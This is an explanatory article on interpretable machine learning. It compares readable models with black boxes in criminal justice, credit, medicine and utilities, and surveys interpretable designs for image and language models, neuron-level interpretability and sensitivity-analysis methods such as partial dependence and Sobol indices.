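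The contrast between two features and 137 is somewhat misleading, because no single COMPAS score uses the whole questionnaire. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a New Mexico jail that still uses the system, notes that the violence score has five inputs, including current age and history of violence. Their weights remain secret. In a talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calculates that if clerks enter each of 137 answers wrongly 1% of the time, 75% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁷) contain a mistake, but each mistake affects only the scores that use that answer. A mistake can still do serious harm. Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, whereas he could have checked a three-rule list himself.

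Readable rules also help to explain the racial disparity that made COMPAS notorious. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulation, recounts ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk. The CORELS rule lists don't mention race, yet their errors had almost the same imbalance. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. These findings don't make the imbalance acceptable, but when people can read the rules, they can debate whether a court should count youth and past charges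 against a defendant, rather than guess what the formula contains.

### Kentucky, where boosted trees won

Matching COMPAS shows that a court gains little accuracy from a secret formula. The best evidence on whether a complicated formula would add accuracy comes from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020). The team, which also included Rudin, used 1,954 records from Broward and 250,778 from Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending over six months and two years, for a total of 12 outcomes in each place. The table gives the AUC for reoffending of any kind within two years. The Arnold PSA is a published scorecard that many American courts already use.

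| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| CART tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Three-row scorecard | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Arnold PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – |

In Broward, the differences among the top three models are well within the variation between test samples. In Kentucky, XGBoost beat the best readable model on all 12 outcomes, by 0.4 to 1.5 points of AUC. Wang and colleagues describe the readable models as performing approximately as well, which is fair as a comment on the size of the gap. For the outcome in the table, XGBoost would correctly order 8 more pairs of people in every 1,000 than the EBM. But luck is unlikely to explain a lead on all 12 outcomes, even though the outcomes overlap. Kentucky also has over 100 times as many records as Broward, which may have had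 too few people to reveal a small gap.

The EBM trained so slowly on the Kentucky data that the team tried only one group of settings for it, against six for XGBoost, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The team also counted CART trees up to ten levels deep as readable, although a tree of that depth can have 1,024 end points, as in Lipton's example. Such a tree was the best "readable" model on one of the 12 outcomes, so a stricter definition might have widened the gap there.

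The scorecard lost by much more, trailing XGBoost by 5.1 points and the EBM by 4.3. It gives a defendant in Kentucky one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A judge can add up the score mentally, but a quarter of a million people share only four scores, and the card cannot rank people with the same score.

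Using a model outside the place where it was trained reduced accuracy more than choosing the wrong kind of model. When the team trained models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky, AUC for the same outcome fell by 5.1 to 8.6 points for the black boxes and large linear models, and by 4.6 to 12.0 points for the interpretable models. A state that bought an XGBoost model trained elsewhere would probably do worse than one that fitted an EBM to its own records.

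### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on about 10,000 loan applicants and invited researchers to build a black box that predicted default, and then to explain it, as a contest. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead of a black box. Ten small models each turn a group of related features into a subscore, and a final model combines the subscores into a risk of default.

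Rudin reports an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806 for this model. The best black boxes her team could build reached 73% (boosted trees) and 0.80 (a neural network). These differences are too small to show that her model was better. Each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points even if all 10,000 applicants had served as test cases, and a larger one if the test set was smaller. Rudin says elsewhere that the two kinds of model performed equally well. Even a tie was awkward for the organisers, who had designed the contest assuming that entrants would need a black box. They gave her team a special Recognition Prize.

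IBM won first prize for a model with six questions. Rudin lists its accuracy as 71.8% and its AUC as 0.62. The AUC looks doubtful, because the data contained nearly as many defaulters as repayers, and on such data a yes/no rule with 71.8% accuracy has an AUC of about 0.72. If the accuracy is right, the shorter model lost two percentage points, so here too the loss came from making a readable model very small.

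Rudin's model also shares a weakness with the scorecard that relied on an outside credit bureau's rating, because the first of the 23 features in the data, "External Risk Estimate", is itself a risk score calculated elsewhere.

### Asthma in the pneumonia data

The third case began in the 1990s, when American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network had the highest AUC, 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another member of the project had trained a program that learned readable rules from the same data, and one of these rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

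Doctors knew this was wrong as medical advice, and they knew how it had arisen. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and as a result these patients died at a lower rate than others. The pattern in the records was real, but it came from the treatment that the model was supposed to help allocate. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they feared that it had learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed.

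Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with several colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms, the kind that EBM software now produces, to 46 features from the records of 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a plot that doctors could read. Heart disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients too had received faster and more intensive care.

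Testing the model on held-out patients could not have revealed the fault. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 15% would die without it. The held-out patients also got intensive care, so a model that predicts 5% for them scores best. A doctor who corrects the prediction to 15% makes the test score worse. But if a hospital uses the uncorrected model to decide whom to send home, three times as many of its asthma patients may die.

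With an additive model, the doctor can make that correction by editing one curve. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less reliable, because the model could learn the same pattern from features that correlate with asthma, such as an inhaler prescription. The doctor still has to recognise that the pattern is wrong. Few would miss the error in the asthma curve, but they could easily overlook a similar error in a curve that looks plausible.

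### Manholes in New York

From 2007 Rudin worked with Con Edison, New York's electricity company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, results from a new inspection programme and records of cables laid as early as the 1880s. Rudin told Scallan that she began with a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense.

On the original data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and Rudin recalls that boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But she could show a logistic regression to the company's engineers, and their comments led the team to correct the records, drop false assumptions about how the data arose and redefine parts of the problem. After several rounds of this, the most accurate models the team found were small ones with meaningful features.

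Rudin calls the improvement significant but gives no figure. She told Scallan that accuracy became "much better than the black boxes ever hoped to get". She was comparing simple models on repaired data with black boxes on unrepaired data, and boosted trees might have gained just as much from the repairs. The case is therefore stronger evidence for using readable models while preparing the data than for choosing them over black boxes afterwards.

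In New York and in the pneumonia project, the test cases came from the same records as the training cases and had the same faults, so test scores could not reveal the problem. Someone who knew the subject had to see what the model had learned. Better records made manhole fires easier to predict, but correcting the asthma curve lowers the pneumonia model's measured accuracy on the hospital's old data. A team that judged every change by its test score would therefore undo the asthma correction.

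Such faults can be found even if the final model is not readable. In the 1990s, a separate set of rules exposed the asthma pattern while the network was still a black box. Rudin gives a similar example from radiology, where a neural network had learned to respond to the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word describes the machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. She believes that an interpretable model would have revealed this, and grants that an explained black box would have too. A readable model has the advantage of showing everything it has learned, so a reader may find faults that nobody thought to look for.

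### Who publishes the comparisons

Most of these case studies come from advocates of interpretable models. Rudin worked on CORELS, Kentucky, FICO and the manholes, and Caruana helped to develop the type of model that did best on pneumonia. This probably affects which cases become known, though it is no reason to doubt their figures. A researcher who finds that a rule list does much worse than a neural network has little reason to write a paper about it, and a lender that finds the same has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Kentucky is an exception, since Rudin's group published results in which the interpretable models came second, although the group wrote in the abstract that they can perform "just as well".

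All of the outcomes are also noisy, which tends to shrink the accuracy gap between simple and complex models. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, despite working on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Problems in those fields are mostly noisy, so her experience is a poor guide to other fields.

Rudin suggests that any organisation introducing a black box for such decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would produce a fairer sample. A stricter version would forbid the black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, but someone would then have to decide whether 0.751 and 0.759 count as equal. The weaker rule would put both numbers on record, even when the interpretable model was much less accurate.

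### What a refused customer can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects on them is fully automated. In 2018 Rudin objected that nobody knew whether the information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

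A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for the customer to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

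The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to a data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. American defendants have had less success. Eric Loomis argued that Wisconsin had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS, but the state's highest court allowed the use of the score even though its formula remained secret.

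An interpretable model does not automatically satisfy the European ruling. If a bank's model had three rules, the bank could tell a refused applicant which one applied, and that would probably be enough. If the model were an EBM with 40 curves and 200 pairwise maps, sending her the plots would give her the kind of detail that the Court considered useless. The bank would have to pick out the few terms that mattered most in her case, which it could at least do exactly.

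Some kinds of post-hoc explanation may be enough, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that reaches the same decisions from different features, such as the one that attributed the decision to the applicant's postcode.

The Court's suggestion, however, is a post-hoc explanation that works for any model. The bank can lower the applicant's debts by $1,000, run the network again and report that it would then have approved the loan. That report is true even if nobody understands the network's weights. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for serious decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. One applicant may find it easy to pay off $1,000, while another would rather change jobs. Changing one input also reveals little about how the network uses the rest of the application. An applicant who suspects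 that it penalised her for her age would learn nothing from the statement about debt, and only someone with access to the network, such as an authority that obtains it, can test her suspicion.

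## Training experiments on images and language

Each of the perhaps 20 columns in a loan application means something, but almost none of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels means anything alone. If the camera moves by the width of one pixel, nearly all the numbers change, even though the picture still shows the same thing. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the order of pixels and words matters.

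The readable models used for tables fail on images. An edge in a photograph is a place where two neighbouring pixels differ. A bird may be dark against a bright sky or pale against dark leaves, so neither pixel's brightness alone reveals the edge. This is the same pattern as the borrowers who default when their loan and income are in different currencies, and a model with one curve per pixel cannot represent it. Adding a map for that pair of pixels would help with one edge, but a beak is an arrangement of many edges and can appear anywhere in the frame. Neural networks can handle this because they learn their own features. Early layers typically respond to edges, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. To read such a model, a person has to be able to read the features it has learned.

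Image labels also contain too little noise to hide a gap in accuracy, so a model that makes 5 more mistakes per 100 images scores about 5 points lower on a test. Language is noisier, because many different words could come next in a sentence, but developers test language models on millions of words, which is enough to detect very small differences between them.

For tabular data, Rudin and colleagues generally prefer *fully interpretable* models, whose whole calculation a person can follow. For images, they accept networks that are only partly interpretable, as long as the intermediate steps make visual sense. They maintain that such networks lose no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks, and cite several designs as evidence. The published results for two of these designs are more mixed.

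### Comparing patches with known birds

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. Rudin was one of its designers. Their main test was to identify 200 species of birds. The model works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers that summarise one region.
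2. The model stores ten *prototypes* for each species, and each prototype is also a list of 128 numbers. For every prototype, the model finds the cell at the smallest distance d and computes a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A close match gives a high value and a distant one a value near zero.
3. The last layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. If a photograph has a similarity of 3.0 to a red crown with a weight of 1.2, and 1.5 to a striped wing with a weight of 1.0, these two prototypes add 5.1 to the score.

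Training pulls each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training photograph of that species, which a user can look at. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities to these prototypes to classify a photograph, whereas a saliency map highlights part of a picture after the model has classified it.

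Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on top of six standard networks and compared each version with the same network trained in the usual way. The table gives the accuracy on 5,794 test photographs, cropped to show the bird.

| Underlying network | Unconstrained | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |
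| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |

ProtoPNet improved the two weakest networks and made the other four less accurate. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, or about 200 more misidentified birds. The best accuracy from any single network was 82.3% without prototypes and 80.2% with them. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but three networks without prototypes would probably also do better together than one. The combined ProtoPNet model also has 6,000 prototypes to look through.

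The prototypes also explain less than they seem to. A user can see that the model matched this crown with that one, but not whether the match was based on colour, texture or lighting. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that even ordinary JPEG compression could produce matches that made no sense to a person. KernelICL has the same difficulty. Only the last step is readable in either model, so a loan officer could see the five nearest borrowers but not why the network placed them near.

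### Naming the concepts first

A *concept bottleneck model* replaces the patches with words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, takes the picture x and scores each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". The second part, f, predicts the label ŷ from these scores ĉ alone. Somebody therefore has to label the training pictures with concepts as well as species, which is the main practical drawback.

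The developer can train the two parts one after the other, or train them jointly by minimising

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how closely the scores must follow the human labels.

An unconstrained network misidentified the species in 17.5% of the bird photographs. With 112 concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck got 19.9% wrong, and the one trained in sequence got 24.3% wrong. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts, the bottleneck did slightly better than the unconstrained network, with a typical error in grading arthritis of about 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. The difference between the two tasks makes sense, because doctors define the arthritis grade largely by bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, which were both among the ten concepts, while bird species are not defined by the 112 concepts.

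The attraction of the design is that a user can correct it. Suppose that f grades a knee as

0.5 + 1.5 × (bone spur) + 1.0 × (narrowing)

and that g gives the spur a score of 0.1 and the narrowing 0.8. The predicted grade is 1.45. A radiologist who can see a spur on the X-ray changes 0.1 to 1, and the grade rises to 2.8 without any retraining. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the recorded labels, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A ProtoPNet user has no equivalent, since there is no right value to type in for the similarity between two crowns.

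### What leaks through a concept score

Corrections work only if a score measures the concept it is named after. The scores are usually decimals rather than yes-or-no values, and the extra digits can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call *leakage*.

Suppose that two species both have red heads and are alike in every other listed concept. A bottleneck that passes on only the listed concepts cannot tell them apart. But joint training rewards g for anything that helps f, so g may learn to score "red head" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. f can then separate them with a threshold of 0.94. A user who reads the scores sees two birds with red heads and cannot tell that the model is using, say, the shape of the tail. If the user changes 0.91 to 1, the model switches to the wrong species, even though the bird does have a red head.

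Scores have room for such messages because ten scores with two decimals can distinguish about 100¹⁰ kinds of case, while ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,024. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". From those two scores, a model could tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even among digits that were neither 4 nor 5.

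Leakage makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. The jointly trained bird model was 4.4 points more accurate than the one trained in sequence, and some of that gain may have come from information that the concept names do not describe. An auditor can check by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and testing the model again. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was relying on the decimals, although some of them may have reflected real uncertainty, such as whether a blurred wing had a given feature. The rounded model is the fairer one to compare with a black box because it is the one a user can read.

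### Language models with a concept layer

A list of 112 concepts cannot cover all of English. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) found in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that a network with a concept layer was competitive with ordinary networks at classifying text. To generate text, however, they had to add a second layer of unnamed features and train that layer to hold as little information about the named concepts as possible.

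The largest attempt so far comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a model that forces each prediction through an explicit concept module, so users can check which concepts contributed to any *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. They report no loss of performance. In February 2026 the company released such a model, Steerling, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) puts its results within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Users can also turn a concept up or down while the model is writing, without retraining it.

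These results make a large loss of ability unlikely, but they don't measure the loss, because models trained on different amounts of data usually also differ in data quality and design. Measuring it would require a comparison with a model that has the same size and training data but no concept module, similar to the paired comparisons in the ProtoPNet table.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) reports that ability and interpretability both improved with scale, over a thousandfold range of computing power. This counts against the idea that concept modules work only in small models, but it does not by itself rule out a constant loss of accuracy. If an ordinary model's error fell from 40% to 20% while the concept model's fell from 43% to 23%, both models would improve with scale and the gap would still be three percentage points.

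In a forum discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objected that the concept layer comes right at the end of the network. Training pushes its values to match labelled concepts, so the model might look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. If every prediction passes through the concept layer, its values must affect the output. But a value labelled "legal language" could still carry other information, as the score for "red head" did. The concept layer also doesn't make the earlier layers, which do most of the computing, any easier to interpret.

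### Transformers with most weights removed

OpenAI took a different approach, which requires no list of concepts. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons then process each position separately. A *neuron* is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, each neuron has connections to thousands of others, so it is very hard to trace what depends on what. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained transformers that lack most of these connections.

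1. They trained the models to predict the next token in Python code. After each training step, the program set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived, so a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would keep two on average.
2. They chose simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it.
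3. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still did the task well. What remains is the *circuit*, and its size is the number of connections in it.

In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the quotation has to close. A person can follow the whole circuit, much like a short rule list.

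The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar error on the training task. In the reverse test, the researchers removed only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. Each circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for its task.

The models compared have the same predictive error but can differ in size. When the researchers held total size fixed, they measured a trade-off in which sparser models had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off because, with more neurons to choose from, they can reach the same error with smaller circuits. However, the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Steerling has 8 billion parameters.

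The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need. They needed 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full grids of numbers and save little time when most are zero. That is too much for an AI company to use on a leading model. Penalising long connections restricts a network less, and Seet and colleagues cite one such method that made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, though only on small tasks.

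A circuit for one task also explains its weights only partly, because the same weight may do something else in another circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines weights one at a time. In OpenAI's sparse coding model and a small sparse model trained on stories, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had individual explanations, unlike in the dense models used for comparison. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially explained, which inflates the total. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained without any analysis.

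OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. This keeps the dense model's ability. But the sparse model is then a surrogate, so it is open to Rudin's objection that the two models could reach the same answers in different ways. The bridges make such a difference harder to miss, because mixtures of sparse and dense layers must also predict well.

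### Ordinary neurons may be readable already

Researchers built these special designs because the parts of ordinary networks seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are *polysemantic*, responding to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximately re-express the activations as a longer list of cleaner features.

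In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who had found the early evidence for superposition, announced that they had misread it. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping the size and the training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained model's. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, so in this case the same changes helped both learning and interpretability.

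Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used weaker tools on an older model and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis, so the figure is better read as "most" than as a measurement.

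Other results support the same conclusion and rely less on such judgements. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that circuits traced through ordinary neurons could be as sparse as circuits traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure does not count neurons like the "John" one, which serves unrelated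 facts in separate questions.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested written descriptions of neurons. AI agents experimented on each neuron and described it, and a judge model used the description to predict where the neuron would be active. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off, replacing its strong activations with values guessed from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

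These are post-hoc explanations, though of the network's own parts, and the scores measure their fidelity. A 95% score is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. If a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it is active, the judge will flag 95 of those 100 passages and 495 of the others. The neuron is then active in only about one in six flagged passages. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

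### From one neuron to a whole computation

Sceptics mostly dispute how much these findings explain. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton was describing how well people understand the whole model, while Cammarata was counting the parts that have a clear label. In Lipton's terms, readable neurons would bring a network closer to being decomposable but would not make it simulatable.

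Suppose a bank's network has one neuron that is active when the applicant earns dollars and another that is active when the loan is in dollars. Even perfect descriptions of both neurons would omit the fact that the network refuses applicants whose income and loan are in different currencies, because that rule is in the connections to the next layer. In a transformer, part of the computation also happens in the attention layers, which contain no neurons of this kind. A description of the two neurons in the quotation-mark circuit would therefore omit the step that carries the signal to the end of the quoted text.

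The number of neurons involved is a further obstacle. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same rise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at ten seconds each would take about 790 hours for one token. The number of neurons per token also rose with model size in the other three families tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

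That count overstates the work if the question is narrow. An auditor who asks why a model chose a single quotation mark doesn't need everything that went into the prediction, and circuits for particular behaviours can be far smaller. Facts are harder, because Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get one wrong. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a person could interpret them individually but would have to collect many of them.

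Descriptions drawn from ordinary text also don't guarantee anything about strange text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing them on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on attempts to make it break its safety rules. This is a good suggestion because people who worry about a model's hidden behaviour mostly worry about unusual inputs.

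Single neurons can be useful even to someone who doesn't follow the whole computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

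## Varying the inputs to see what a model responds to

A bank can also study a model without looking inside it. It can take one application, raise the applicant's debts by $1,000, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. This works for a neural network, an EBM or a secret formula, as long as the bank can run the model on inputs of its choice. Engineers call this *sensitivity analysis*. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, trace it to the 1970s and 1980s and list uses from nuclear safety to environmental modelling. They argue that machine-learning researchers later reinvented several of its tools under other names.

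Such experiments show how the model behaves, but whether taking on $1,000 of debt makes a real borrower riskier is a separate causal question.

### One curve per case, and their average

An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve starts from one real case. The analyst replaces one feature with each value in its range, keeps the other features as recorded, and plots the predictions. For case i and a value v of the chosen feature,

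ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, other features of case i)

*Partial dependence*, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves over all n cases:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of case i)

To find the partial dependence at age 30, the analyst sets every borrower's age to 30, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. Repeating this for 31, 32 and so on gives the rest of the curve.

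The average can hide a strong effect. Suppose a model predicts that borrowers default when their income and loan are in different currencies. Let x₁ be the currency of the income and x₂ that of the loan, with +1 for dollars and −1 for euros. The model is f = x₁x₂, where +1 means repayment and −1 means default. The income and loan currencies are independent, and each is equally likely to be dollars or euros, so the four combinations are equally common.

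| Income (x₁) | Loan (x₂) | Prediction | Prediction with x₁ set to −1 | Prediction with x₁ set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show each borrower's ICE curve. The curves slope upwards for dollar loans and downwards for euro loans, and their average, the partial dependence, is 0 at both ends. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the currency of the income doesn't matter, although changing it reverses every prediction.

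Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* to expose such cases. In one simulation, a feature raised the outcome by 5 per unit for about half of 1,000 cases and lowered it by 5 per unit for the rest. When they fitted boosted trees to the data, the partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but the individual curves formed a clear cross. They found a milder version in data on house prices around Boston. A random forest's average prediction barely changed with the age of the homes in a district, but the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

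Thousands of overlapping curves are hard to read, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Goldstein and colleagues suggest shifting all the curves to start from the same point and colouring them by a second feature. Newer methods use a small tree to sort the cases into groups within which the curves are nearly parallel, then plot one average per group. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* uses this idea to decide where its model needs separate curves. In the currency example, a single split on the loan's currency gives two groups whose averages are exactly right.

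Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proved that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive approximation of the model, measured by squared error. The variance the curves miss comes from interactions, which account for all of the variance when f = x₁x₂. If the curves reproduce 85% of the variance in a network's predictions, no additive model could reproduce more. A bank that publishes these plots to explain its network therefore leaves out exactly what the best additive copy would lose, while the network still uses the interactions behind the other 15% to decide on loans.

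### One number per feature

An analyst with 40 features may want a score for each before looking at any curves. Breiman's scrambling of the hepatitis data was an early form of *permutation importance*:

importance of feature j = (average loss with column j shuffled) − (average loss with the real data)

Shuffling a column gives each borrower someone else's value. The column keeps the same values overall but loses its connection with the outcome and with the other columns. If the currency model predicts every outcome correctly, shuffling the income column gives about half of the borrowers the wrong currency and reverses their predictions. Each reversed prediction is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the average loss rises from 0 to about 2. Permutation importance thus detects the effect that partial dependence missed.

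*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the model's output instead of measuring its errors, so they need no recorded outcomes. For independent inputs, each feature has a first-order index S and a total index T:

Sⱼ = Var(E[f | xⱼ]) / Var(f)

Tⱼ = E[Var(f | all features except xⱼ)] / Var(f)

S is the share of the variance that disappears, on average, once xⱼ is known. T is the share that remains, on average, when everything except xⱼ is known. In the currency example, the average prediction is 0 whether a borrower earns dollars or euros, so S₁ = 0. If only the loan's currency is known, the prediction is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so all of the variance remains and T₁ = 1. The loan's currency has the same two indices. The total indices add up to 2 because each includes the same interaction. Analysts recognise an interaction by a large gap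 between T and S.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, explain why analysts settle for these two numbers. A complete breakdown has a term for every feature, pair, triple and so on, which makes 1,023 terms for ten features. The usual way to estimate T is as follows:
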